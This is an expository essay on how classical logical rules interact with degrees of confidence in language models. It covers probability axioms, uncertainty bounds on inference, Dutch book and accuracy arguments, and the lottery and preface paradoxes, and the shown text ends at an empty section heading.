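# Whether Language Models with Degrees of Confidence Can Keep the Rules of Classical Logic

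## Classical rules, confidence and contradiction

Classical logic is the standard theory of valid argument. It treats every claim as either true or false, and an argument as valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are all true. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Both are relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a user can ask a model how confident it is in an unsettled claim and then ask about logically related claims.

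Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that a team from UEFA, the European football confederation, will win the 2030 men's World Cup. Call this claim A, and let B be an unrelated claim, such as that it will rain in Madrid on the day of the final. What numbers should the model then give to "A or B", "not A" and "A or not A"? If A were known to be true, the classical rules would make "A or B" true, "not A" false and "A or not A" true. But those rules apply to truth and falsity, and none of them covers a probability of 0.6.

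Whether any way of assigning numbers between 0 and 1 respects the classical rules is a question of principle. It is easily confused with the factual question of whether the numbers that actual models produce respect those rules. Even if such an assignment is possible, actual models may not produce one.

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next fragment. To produce an answer, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on very large collections of writing, and usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This procedure does not directly produce a number for the model's confidence in a claim A, so an investigator has to choose a way to get one, called a readout. Possible readouts include asking the model to state a number, looking up the probability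 it assigns to the word "yes", and counting how often it gives the same answer.

### The rules

The discussion below relies mainly on six principles. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ⊢ means "therefore". When nothing stands to the left of ⊢, the claim on its right needs no premises.

| Principle | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction introduction | From A, infer "A or B", for any B | A ⊢ A ∨ B |
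| Conjunction introduction | From A and B taken separately, infer "A and B" | A, B ⊢ A ∧ B |
| Modus ponens | From A and "if A then B", infer B | A, A → B ⊢ B |
| Disjunctive syllogism | From "A or B" and "not A", infer B | A ∨ B, ¬A ⊢ B |
| Excluded middle | "A or not A" holds for every A | ⊢ A ∨ ¬A |
| Non-contradiction | "A and not A" holds for no A | ⊢ ¬(A ∧ ¬A) |

The classical rules rest on fixed meanings for "not", "and", "or" and "if". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives the usual definitions: a negation is true exactly when the claim it negates is false, a disjunction (an "or" claim) is true exactly when at least one of its parts is true, and a conditional is true unless its "if" part is true and its "then" part false. A conjunction is true exactly when both parts are true. Disjunction introduction follows immediately, since if A is true then at least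 one of A and B is true, whatever B is. The rule looks odd in conversation because B can be any claim. Someone who knows that a UEFA team won would normally just say so, and "a UEFA team won or pigs can fly" sounds like a joke, but it is true if a UEFA team won.

Disjunctive syllogism lets us infer B from "A or B" and "not A" by eliminating A. This assumes that a claim and its negation cannot both be true, and some non-classical logicians reject that assumption.

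"Not A" means only that A is false. "A team from outside UEFA will win" is a stronger claim, because the organisers might cancel the tournament, and then no team would win. Logicians call two statements contradictories if exactly one must be true, and contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) reports Aristotle's example of Socrates. If Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false, while "Socrates is not sick" is true. A tester who asks a model about A and then about a win for a team from outside UEFA has therefore asked about contraries, so the two answers need not add up to one.

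Non-contradiction and excluded middle are also easy to confuse with each other. As Suber explains in *Non-Contradiction and Excluded Middle*, non-contradiction means that at most one of A and "not A" is true, and excluded middle means that at least one is. Both principles are needed to guarantee that exactly one is true. The two formulas are equivalent in a two-valued logic, but only because both are true in every case, as all such formulas are equivalent. Someone can still give up either principle and keep the other. Without excluded middle, neither statement in some pairs may be true, which leaves the world "underdetermined", in Suber's word, while without non-contradiction both statements in some pairs may be true.

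### Excluded middle and bivalence

Bivalence is the principle that every claim is either true or false. It differs from excluded middle, though writers often treat the two as the same. Excluded middle is a formula, A ∨ ¬A, that is a theorem of some logics and not others, while bivalence is a statement about the truth values of claims. Some logics have excluded middle as a theorem without requiring every claim to be true or false.

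The step from excluded middle to bivalence looks trivial. Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not. If there will be, the sentence "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true, and if not, it is false. So the sentence is true or false.

Aristotle thought that bivalence would leave nothing in the future to chance, because the battle is bound to happen if the sentence is already true today and cannot happen if it is already false. On the reading that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, he gave up bivalence for such sentences but kept excluded middle. He held that it is necessary that the battle either will or will not take place, though neither half is yet true. Anyone who follows him has to reject one of the "if" steps in the short argument above. Supervaluationists do this by evaluating the sentence separately in each possible future. The battle takes place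 in some futures and not in others, so the sentence is neither true nor false outright. But in every future the battle either takes place or does not, so the "or" claim is true outright.

Other readers of the same chapter disagree. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz took it as a reason to drop excluded middle too, while Abelard, in the twelfth century, held that a sentence about the future is true if things turn out as it states, even though nobody knows this yet. In the World Cup forecast, a model that labels A "neither true nor false" has departed from bivalence, but the label leaves open whether it also rejects excluded middle.

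### Degrees of belief and degrees of truth

The number 0.6 can be a credence, which is how confident someone is that A is true, or a degree of truth, which is how true A is. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains, these run from 0 for "totally false" to 1 for "totally true", with partial truth in between. Fuzzy logic is meant for imprecise claims such as "Petr is young".

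Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, gives an example that distinguishes degrees of belief from degrees of truth. Tek is borderline tall, and everyone present knows his exact height. On a degree theory, "Tek is tall" might be true to degree 0.4. Bob uses the word "tall" a little more generously than Cam does, so he is more inclined to call Tek tall. Bob and Cam therefore have different degrees of belief in the same claim, although its degree of truth, if it has one, is the same for both.

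The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith proposed a formula linking degrees of belief to degrees of truth, on which a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth. The formula multiplies the degree of truth the claim would have in each possible situation by how likely the believer thinks that situation is, then adds the results. One believer can reach 0.6 for "Don is tall" by being sure that Don's height makes the claim 0.6 true (1 × 0.6). Another can reach 0.6 by thinking it 60 per cent likely that Don is clearly tall and 40 per cent likely that he is clearly not (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0). Keefe objects that the formula gives Bob and Cam the same degree of belief once they know Tek's height, because it treats degrees of truth as facts about the world and so does not allow their judgements to differ. The objection seems right, but the arithmetic still shows that believers in quite different states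 can have the same degree of belief, and a listener who hears only "0.6" cannot tell them apart.

Whether the numbers are read as degrees of truth or as probabilities often affects how they are combined. Degree theorists commonly give a disjunction the higher of the degrees of its two parts, a conjunction the lower, and a negation one minus the degree of the original claim. Under these rules, if A is true to degree 0.6, then "not A" is true to degree 0.4 and "A or not A" to degree 0.6. If 0.6 is instead the probability of A, then "A or not A" has probability 1.

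Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, repeat an objection by Timothy Williamson to the higher-and-lower rule. As a man drifts off to sleep, there is a moment when "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are true to the same middling degree. The rule then gives that degree to "he is awake and he is asleep", which ought to have no chance of being true. Iacona and Iaquinto instead assign a weight to each of a range of ways to make the language precise, and define a claim's degree of truth as the total weight of those on which it is true. These degrees behave exactly like probabilities. They also offer a second interpretation of the same formal system, in which the numbers measure something epistemic, closer to how acceptable a claim is to a rational person. So someone can believe in degrees of truth without accepting the higher-and-lower rule, and what the numbers measure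 is a separate question from how they combine.

### What "undecided" can mean

A claim may be undecided only because the speaker does not know whether it is true. "There was a sea battle yesterday" is true or false whatever anyone has heard about it, but a person who has not heard the news might give it 0.6. A language model is in this position with any event that took place after its developers collected its training text. Whether it is also in this position with the World Cup forecast depends on the dispute about the future. If Abelard was right, A is already true or false, and the model does not know which. If Aristotle was right, A is not yet settled, and even complete knowledge of the present would not show whether it is true.

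Vagueness is a separate issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes borderline cases that are relative to a method of inquiry from those that are absolute. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son counts as obese can calculate his body mass index, and if that doesn't settle the question, she can check a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle it, in which case the problem is the word "obese" and not her instruments. Proponents of the epistemic theory of vagueness disagree, holding that the word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find and that vagueness is therefore a kind of ignorance. The forecast A specifies UEFA to avoid this problem. If the wording had been "a European team", a win for Türkiye, most of whose territory lies in Asia, would have left people arguing about whether the forecast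 had come true.

In mathematics, a claim may be undecided because nobody has proved or refuted it. Suber (1997) gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number except 2 is the sum of two primes, which by then had gone two centuries without being proved or disproved. Most mathematicians would say that the conjecture is already either true or false and that they don't yet know which. The intuitionists, a school that goes back to L. E. J. Brouwer, accept excluded middle ("A or not A") in reasoning about infinite sets only when they have a proof of A or a proof of "not A", so they do not accept it for an open conjecture like Goldbach's.

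These senses can combine in one claim. Keefe imagines never having met Tom, the grown son of two old friends. Judging by his parents' heights, he is probably borderline tall. Hesitation over "Tom is tall" then comes partly from not having seen him and partly from the vagueness of "tall", and measuring him would remove only the first part.

### Three failures that go by the name of contradiction

The plainest contradiction is to assert both A and "not A". A model does this if it answers yes to both "Will a UEFA team win?" and "Is it false that a UEFA team will win?" Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction is that the same thing cannot be both true and not true of something at the same time and in the same respect. Two answers therefore do not contradict each other if they use an ambiguous word in different senses, or if one was given before the tournament and the other is a revision made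 after the semi-finals. Aristotle also made the psychological claim that nobody can even believe a contradiction, but a person testing a language model should not assume this.

A model's credences can be incoherent even when it asserts nothing. Credences are coherent when a single probability distribution, meaning an assignment of numbers that obeys the axioms of probability, could produce all of them. If the model gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to "not A", its credences are incoherent, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to one. Giving 0.6 to A and 0.4 to "not A" is not a contradiction, though it can look like half-believing both sides of one. Each number measures confidence in one claim taken alone, and confidence in "A and not A" is a separate number.

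The remaining failure lies in what a reasoner infers. In classical logic a contradiction entails every claim, a result logicians call explosion. From A and "not A", a reasoner can derive that it will rain in Madrid on the day of the final, and can equally derive that it will stay dry. But a reasoner can accept both A and "not A" without drawing these conclusions. People with an unnoticed inconsistency in their beliefs do not start believing things at random, and in a paraconsistent logic a contradiction does not entail every claim, so the derivation is not available. Incoherent credences do not lead to explosion by themselves either, because the classical rules start from premises that someone has accepted, and a credence of 0.6 falls short of acceptance.

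## How probability preserves classical inference

Probability theory extends the classical rules to credences that fall short of acceptance by treating a credence as a share of possibilities. It assigns a weight of zero or more to each way the unsettled claims could turn out, with the weights adding up to one. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. Within each possibility, every claim is true or false and classical logic applies unchanged. Numbers such as 0.6 appear only when the weights are added up.

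The forecast A (a UEFA team wins the 2030 World Cup) and the claim B (it rains in Madrid on the day of the final) allow four possibilities: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true. Any four non-negative weights that add up to one form a probability distribution over these possibilities, even if the opinions they represent are odd.

### The axioms

Mathematicians usually define probability for sets of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives an equivalent definition for sentences, which suits questions about logic better. A probability function P assigns a number to every sentence that one can build from some basic claims with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and it meets three conditions:

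- **Non-negativity.** P(A) is never below 0.
- **Tautologies.** P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, a sentence that comes out true whatever the truth values of its parts.
- **Finite additivity.** P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B) if logic rules out that A and B are both true.

The last two conditions use the classical notions of a tautology and of claims that cannot both be true, so one must choose a logic before applying them. In this sense, as the philosopher Ernest Adams remarked, probability theory presupposes classical logic.

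Probability preserves excluded middle because "A or not A" is a tautology and so has probability 1, whatever the value of P(A). Since A and "not A" exclude each other, additivity gives P(A) + P(¬A) = 1, which is negation complementarity. If P(A) is 0.6, P(¬A) must be 0.4. Non-contradiction is also a tautology, so "A and not A" has probability 0. Someone who is only 0.6 confident that a UEFA team will win can therefore be fully certain that it either will or will not, and that it won't do both.

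Disjunction introduction takes one more step. "A or B" is true either because A is true or because A is false and B is true. These two cases exclude each other, so

P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(¬A ∧ B).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A ∨ B) is at least P(A), whatever B is. The same reasoning works for any claim C that A entails. C is true in every possibility where A is true, so P(C) is at least P(A).

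### How far two credences fix a third

Suppose now that P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.3. The axioms do not settle the probability of "A or B", because it depends on how often the two claims are true together. The general formula is P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∧ B), which subtracts the overlap because the sum counts it twice. Three ways of distributing the weights show the range:

| Relation between A and B | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | P(A ∨ B) | P(A ∧ B) |
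|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B true only when A is | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Never true together | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The first and last rows are the extremes, so the disjunction lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and the conjunction between 0 and 0.3. In general, the probability of a disjunction is at least that of its more probable part and at most the sum of the two, or 1 if the sum is larger. The probability of a conjunction is at most that of its less probable part. If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the parts must overlap, and the probability of the conjunction is at least the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. With 0.6 and 0.7, for example, it is at least 0.3.

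The middle row is the sensible one for football and weather, but credences can be coherent without being sensible. A model that answered 0.9 for "A or B" would be coherent, even though that answer implies that rain in Madrid and a UEFA victory never happen together. Only an answer below 0.6 or above 0.9 breaks the axioms.

### Why credence is not truth-functional

The classical connectives are truth-functional, which means that the truth values of A and B determine the truth value of "A or B". Credences don't generally work this way, because no fixed formula gives P(A ∨ B) from P(A) and P(B) alone. For example, when a fair coin is tossed, heads and tails each have probability 0.5. "Heads or tails" has probability 1, but "heads or heads" is equivalent to "heads" and has probability 0.5. The formula would have to return two different results from the same inputs. Conjunction fails in the same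 way, since "heads and tails" has probability 0 and "heads and heads" has probability 0.5. Negation is the exception, because P(¬A) is always 1 − P(A).

The probability of a disjunction depends on more than the probabilities of its parts. For a fair coin, "heads or heads" has probability 0.5 and "heads or tails" has probability 1, although each part has probability 0.5. Taking the higher of the parts' probabilities gives 0.5 for both disjunctions, which is wrong for "heads or tails", and adding them gives 1 for both, which is wrong for "heads or heads".

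Hans Reichenbach and Hugues Leblanc regarded probabilities as generalised truth values, which would make probability logic a many-valued logic. Alfred Tarski and Adams objected that the probability of a compound is not a function of the probabilities of its parts. Theodore Hailperin's *Probability logic* (1984) replaces truth with probability. The resulting logic resembles a many-valued one, but the way a formula is put together does not determine its value. Tarski and Adams's objection seems decisive against putting probabilities into truth tables, but it does not affect the classical meaning of "or", which keeps its usual truth table in every possibility. A probability summarises many possibilities, so the probabilities of two claims do not determine how much the claims overlap.

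### How uncertainty passes from premises to conclusion

If the premises of a classically valid argument are true, so is its conclusion. Likewise, if every premise has probability 1, so does the conclusion. Conversely, any argument that preserves probability 1 under every probability function is classically valid. But people rarely have premises with probability 1. Adams and Levine wrote in the 1970s that people who make inferences want some assurance that their conclusions are probable, beyond knowing that they follow from premises they accept.

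Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, proved the basic result, and Adams made it the foundation of his own probability logic. It is easiest to state in terms of uncertainty, which is one minus probability, so that a claim with probability 0.9 has uncertainty 0.1. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

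U(C) ≤ U(A₁) + U(A₂) + … + U(Aₙ).

To see why, take any possibility in which the conclusion is false. Because the argument is valid, at least one premise must also be false there. The total weight of the possibilities in which some premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the weights calculated for each premise separately, because that sum counts a possibility twice if two premises are false in it. Suppes's own proof reaches the same result by adding premises to a conjunction one at a time, then using the fact that the conclusion is at least as probable as the conjunction of everything it follows from.

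Suppose we apply modus ponens to A and "if A then B", each with probability 0.9, where "if" is the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. B is true whenever both premises are true, and each premise has probability 0.1 of being false, so B has probability at least 0.8. B has exactly this probability if A and B are both true with probability 0.8, only A is true with probability 0.1, and neither is true with probability 0.1. A then has probability 0.9, and so does the conditional, which is false only in the second case. More generally, if the premises have probabilities p and r, B has probability at least p + r − 1.

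The loss grows with the number of premises. If a conclusion depends on ten premises that each have probability 0.95, the uncertainties add up to 0.5, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.5. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero. For ten premises, the worst case arises when no two are ever false together. Suppes constructed such a case to show that no better bound holds in general. If the ten premises are statistically independent, the conclusion has probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. Suppes thought the theorem matched a common-sense suspicion of elaborate arguments about politics or people's motives, even when their logic seems faultless. The lottery paradox depends on the same accumulation of small uncertainties.

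The theorem also explains why disjunction introduction loses nothing. It has one premise, so the sum has one term, and "A or B" cannot be more uncertain than A. Excluded middle and non-contradiction need no premises. Their sum is empty, and they keep probability 1. The six principles then divide as follows:

| Principle | Premises | Probability guaranteed if each premise has 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded middle | none | 1 |
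| Non-contradiction | none | 1 |
| Disjunction introduction | one | 0.9 |
| Conjunction introduction | two | 0.8 |
| Modus ponens | two | 0.8 |
| Disjunctive syllogism | two | 0.8 |

These figures are lower bounds, not estimates. In the independent version of the World Cup example, "A or B" has probability 0.72 and "not A" has probability 0.4. Disjunctive syllogism guarantees only that B has a probability of at least 0.12, although its actual probability is 0.3. For undecided claims the bound is often useless, since two premises at 0.5 guarantee nothing about the conclusion. The classical two-premise rules are still valid in such cases, but a reasoner who knows only the premises' probabilities learns very little by applying them.

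The simple sum can also be too pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument from four premises, p, q, r and s, to the conclusion "p, and either q or r", where the premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. These add up to 9/11, but the conclusion doesn't depend on s, and dropping it lowers the bound to 5/11. The conclusion also needs only one of q and r to be true, along with p. Adams and Levine proved a refined theorem that weights each premise by how essential it is. Here p counts fully, q and r count half each, and s doesn't count at all, so the bound falls to 3/11.

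Hailperin had already shown in the 1960s how to find the best possible lower and upper bounds on a conclusion's probability, even when someone knows only a range for each premise. Among the probability distributions that agree with the premises, his method finds those that make the conclusion least and most probable, using a standard type of calculation called linear programming. The method's weakness is that each additional basic claim doubles the number of possibilities, so twenty claims produce more than a million.

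Classical logic and graded confidence are therefore compatible in principle. An argument is classically valid exactly when it obeys the bound on uncertainty for every probability function. If an argument is invalid, its premises can be true while its conclusion is false, and a believer who assigns probability 1 to that possibility breaks the bound by being certain of the premises and certain that the conclusion is false.

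### The trouble with "if"

These results hold for the material conditional, which is often a poor match for "if" in ordinary speech. Suppose the probability of snow in Madrid on the day of the final, in July, is 0.001. As a material conditional, "If it snows in Madrid on the day of the final, pigs will fly" is true whenever there is no snow, so its probability is at least 0.999, but hardly anyone would be confident of it.

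A common alternative is to measure confidence in "if A then B" by the conditional probability of B given A, the share of A's weight that falls on possibilities where B is also true. On this reading the snow sentence gets a probability near 0. Modus ponens still works, and it guarantees a slightly higher minimum probability for B. If A has a probability of 0.9 and the conditional probability is 0.9, B has a probability of at least 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 0.8 for the material conditional. Suppes pointed out the difference and left open which translation is better. Adams later developed a separate logic for this second kind of conditional, which is not truth-functional.

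The choice affects what counts as a mistake. B entails the material conditional "if A then B", so on the classical reading it is a mistake to be more confident of B than of the conditional. On the other reading, this is normal. For example, someone can be confident that a match will go ahead and much less confident that it will go ahead if there is a thunderstorm.

### Betting against incoherent credences

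The axioms are a way to respect the classical rules, but a believer might ask why credences should obey the axioms. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned one answer in passing in a 1926 essay, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published his own version in 1937. The argument treats credences as prices for bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. A believer with credence 0.6 in the claim should regard 0.6 as a fair price at which to buy or sell the ticket. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each at the believer's own price, on which the believer loses money whatever happens.

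Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, state de Finetti's theorem for a finite collection of events: the probabilities someone gives are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. The theorem is exact, and a violation of a classical rule shows how it works. Suppose a believer has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "A or B". A bettor sells the believer a ticket on A for 0.6 and buys from the believer a ticket on "A or B" for 0.5. The bettor now holds 0.1 in cash, and the tickets settle as follows:

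| Outcome | Bettor pays on A | Bettor collects on "A or B" | Bettor's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A is false, B is true | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Both are false | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The bettor gains at least 0.1 without knowing anything about football or the weather. The scheme relies only on the fact that "A or B" is true whenever A is, so the ticket the bettor holds pays out whenever the ticket the bettor sold does. Every other violation of the axioms allows a similar scheme. If someone prices "A or not A" at 0.6, following the higher-of-the-two rule when confidence in A is 0.6, the bettor buys that ticket and collects 1, for a certain gain of 0.4.

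John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the other half of the theorem in 1955. If credences come from a probability distribution, then every bet priced at those credences has an expected value of zero under that distribution, and so does any finite set of such bets. A set that lost money in every possibility would have a negative expected value, so no finite set of these bets can guarantee a loss. Without this half, the argument would give no reason to obey the axioms, since people who obeyed them could be just as exposed to guaranteed losses.

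### Objections to the betting argument

Nobody disputes the theorem's mathematics, but people disagree about what it shows about rational belief. A person with incoherent credences may never meet a clever bettor, and can always refuse to bet. Alan Hájek added that the same prices make a sure gain possible. If the bettor in the example takes the opposite side of both bets, the believer gains at least 0.1. To repair the argument, Hájek supposes that people accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider fair. Coherent believers can then also take sure gains when someone offers them, so incoherence no longer has that advantage to offset the risk of sure loss.

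The argument also assumes that bets that are fair one at a time are fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus home. That person might happily take either of two two-dollar bets but not both. De Finetti tried to avoid such problems by keeping the stakes small, though Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small bets.

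Unrecognised logical truths cause a deeper difficulty. A mathematician may know that a sentence is either logically true or logically false but have no idea which. A credence of 0.5 then seems reasonable, and more honest than guessing 0 or 1, but it permits a Dutch book. The axioms above require certainty only about tautologies, so they allow a credence of 0.5 in Goldbach's conjecture. But some versions require certainty about every necessary truth, and even a tautology can be too long for anyone to recognise. Full coherence seems to be an ideal that no limited reasoner could meet, and it is hard to call such a reasoner irrational for falling short.

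Many philosophers reply that the argument does not depend on anyone losing money. On Ramsey's view, someone who violates the laws of probability makes choices that depend on how the options are described. In the worked example, the believer values a ticket on A above a ticket on "A or B", although the second pays out whenever the first does, and this is a mistake even if nobody exploits it. This reply answers the worry about absent bettors, but it keeps the link to betting, because the fault appears only when credences are combined with a rule for valuing bets.

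Brian Hedden found that this rule assumes negation complementarity, which the argument is meant to establish. In the argument, a ticket on A at price 0.6 is fair because its expected value is zero, with a 0.6 chance of gaining 0.4 balancing a 0.4 chance of losing 0.6. The chance of losing is the believer's credence in "not A", which the calculation assumes is 0.4. If the believer instead has credence 0.6 in both A and "not A", the expected value is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6, or −0.12, and the believer has no reason to call the ticket fair.

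These objections weaken the claim that incoherent believers are always irrational, but they matter much less when the aim is only to measure incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar measure it in language models by the guaranteed profit per unit staked, and they state that nobody can trade on these forecasts. If a set of numbers allows a Dutch book, the numbers cannot all come from one probability distribution, whether or not anyone would accept the bets.

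### The argument from accuracy

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the whole practice of judging beliefs by the choices they lead to. The main alternative is to judge them by how close they come to the truth. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however things turn out. Joel Predd and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2009.

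The usual measure of error is the Brier score. It takes the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it, and adds up or averages the results, so lower is better. Take the believer with 0.6 for A and 0.5 for "A or B" again. The nearest coherent credences are 0.55 for each, and the summed errors are:

| Outcome | Error with 0.6 and 0.5 | Error with 0.55 and 0.55 |
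|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.41 | 0.405 |
| A is false, B is true | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| Both are false | 0.61 | 0.605 |

The coherent credences do better in every row. The gain is small in two of them, but the believer could have known in advance that there would be one, without any evidence about football or weather. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short geometrical proof that covers this case. The two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square. The three outcomes are three of the square's corners, and the coherent points fill the triangle between them. The incoherent point lies just outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The squared error falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.005.

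If a believer's credences are coherent, they have the lowest average squared error when each possibility is weighted by the probability the believer gives it. Any other set of credences must therefore have a larger error in at least one possibility.

The argument depends on how error is measured. Suppose exactly one of three cards is the ace, and a believer gives each card a credence of 1/3. If error is the plain difference without squaring, the total is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3, wherever the ace is. Someone who gives all three cards a credence of 0 has a total error of only 1 in every case, even though those credences are plainly incoherent. Defenders of the argument reject the plain difference as a measure because it rewards people for misreporting their opinions. The result of Predd and colleagues covers a family of measures without this defect, called proper scoring rules. A critic can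 answer that requiring such a measure already favours coherent believers. Still, the requirement has some appeal of its own, and the argument avoids the assumptions about money and choice that cause serious problems for the betting argument.

Neither argument shows that coherent credences are good ones. Moving to the nearest coherent set reduces error only relative to the believer's original incoherent set. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Those forecasts are coherent but almost certainly very inaccurate.

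Both arguments also assume classical logic in their lists of outcomes. The tables above have no row in which A is neither true nor false, and none in which it is both. Someone who thinks such cases are possible would list different outcomes and could end up with different axioms. In 2003, Brian Weatherson similarly formulated axioms of probability based on intuitionistic logic, in which excluded middle is not a theorem, and gave a Dutch book argument for them. If someone doubts that either A or "not A" must be true, the betting argument therefore cannot show them that "A or not A" deserves a credence of 1.

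## Turning confidence into yes-or-no belief

A chatbot that answers "Yes, a UEFA team will win" omits any degree of confidence behind the answer. Many uses of language models require such unqualified answers. A moderation tool either flags a post or leaves it up, an assistant either books a flight or doesn't, and a plain sentence in a report makes its claim without a percentage. Developers of these systems need a rule for converting credences into verdicts, and a poor rule can produce verdicts that violate classical principles the credences satisfy.

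The simplest rule is a threshold. According to the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, a rational agent believes a claim exactly when the agent's credence in it is at least some fixed level, which must be above 1/2 and may be as high as 1 (Staffel 2015, *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*). With a threshold of 0.9, the agent believes claims at 0.9 or more, disbelieves claims at 0.1 or less (because their negations reach 0.9), and suspends judgement on the rest. If the agent has a credence of 0.6 in forecast A, that a UEFA team will win the 2030 World Cup, the agent suspends judgement on it.

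The threshold has to be above 1/2 because otherwise a claim and its negation could both pass. A threshold above 1/2 prevents this only if the credences are coherent. If a model gives 0.95 to both A and "not A", both pass any threshold below 0.95, and the model's beliefs contradict each other.

### The classical rules under a threshold

Disjunction introduction holds at any threshold. "A or B" is at least as probable as A, so if A meets the threshold, "A or B" does too. The same is true of every valid argument with a single premise.

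Excluded middle and non-contradiction also hold, since "A or not A" and "not both A and not A" each have probability 1. But with a threshold of 0.9, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 believes "A or not A" without believing either A or "not A". These beliefs are consistent, and the same thing happens with other disjunctions. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (Billington, 2026) gives the example of a fair lottery with three tickets, where "likely" means true more often than not. "Ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win" is likely, although neither ticket is likely to win.

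Conjunction introduction fails. With a threshold of 0.9, a believer accepts three independent claims that each have a credence of 0.95. The believer also accepts any two of them joined by "and", since their joint probability is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, but suspends judgement on the conjunction of all three, which has a probability of about 0.857. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. At a threshold of 0.99, the same thing happens with three independent claims at 0.995, since any pair has a probability of just over 0.99 and all three together about 0.985.

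Billington gives an even smaller example with three tickets. "Ticket 1 will lose" and "ticket 2 will lose" each have a probability of 2/3, so each is likely, but their conjunction is equivalent to "ticket 3 will win", which has a probability of only 1/3. Billington develops a logic for reasoning with likely claims without using numbers, and requires that such a logic not allow likely claims to be joined freely. A likely claim can still be joined to a certain one, because the conjunction is exactly as probable as the likely claim.

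Modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism fail for a similar reason. Two premises held with confidence 0.9 guarantee a confidence of only 0.8 in the conclusion, so both premises can pass a threshold of 0.9 even if the conclusion doesn't. The conclusion is sure to pass only if the premises' uncertainties add up to 0.1 or less.

### The lottery and the preface

In the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, accepting conjunctions of one's beliefs leads to a contradiction. In Staffel's version, a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and the threshold for belief is 0.99.

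1. It is rational to believe any claim in which one has a credence of at least 0.99.
2. Each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing.
3. So it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose (from 1 and 2).
4. If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction.
5. So it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose (from 3 and 4).
6. It is certain that some ticket will win, so it is rational to believe that too (from 1).
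7. It is never rational to believe two claims that contradict each other.

Steps 5, 6 and 7 cannot all be correct. Raising the threshold avoids this conflict only if it is raised to exactly 1, because a lottery with enough tickets produces the same conflict at any lower threshold.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author writes a long factual book and says in the preface that it is bound to contain mistakes.

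1. The author has checked every statement in the book with care, so it is rational for the author to believe each one.
2. Careful authors nearly always make some mistakes, so it is rational for the author to believe that at least one statement in the book is false.
3. If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction.
4. So it is rational for the author to believe that every statement in the book is true (from 1 and 3).
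5. It is never rational to believe two claims that contradict each other.

Here 2, 4 and 5 conflict, even though the credences behind the author's beliefs are coherent. If the book contains 500 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.01. The author is therefore 99 per cent confident of each statement and more than 99 per cent confident that the book contains an error.

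The preface paradox is harder to escape than the lottery paradox. Many people feel that nobody should flatly believe that a particular ticket will lose, since anyone who did would have no reason to buy it. It is much less attractive to say that a careful author should not believe the sentences in their own book. A chatbot that writes a long factual answer and warns that it can make mistakes is making the same combination of claims as that author.

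### Giving up conjunction introduction or the threshold

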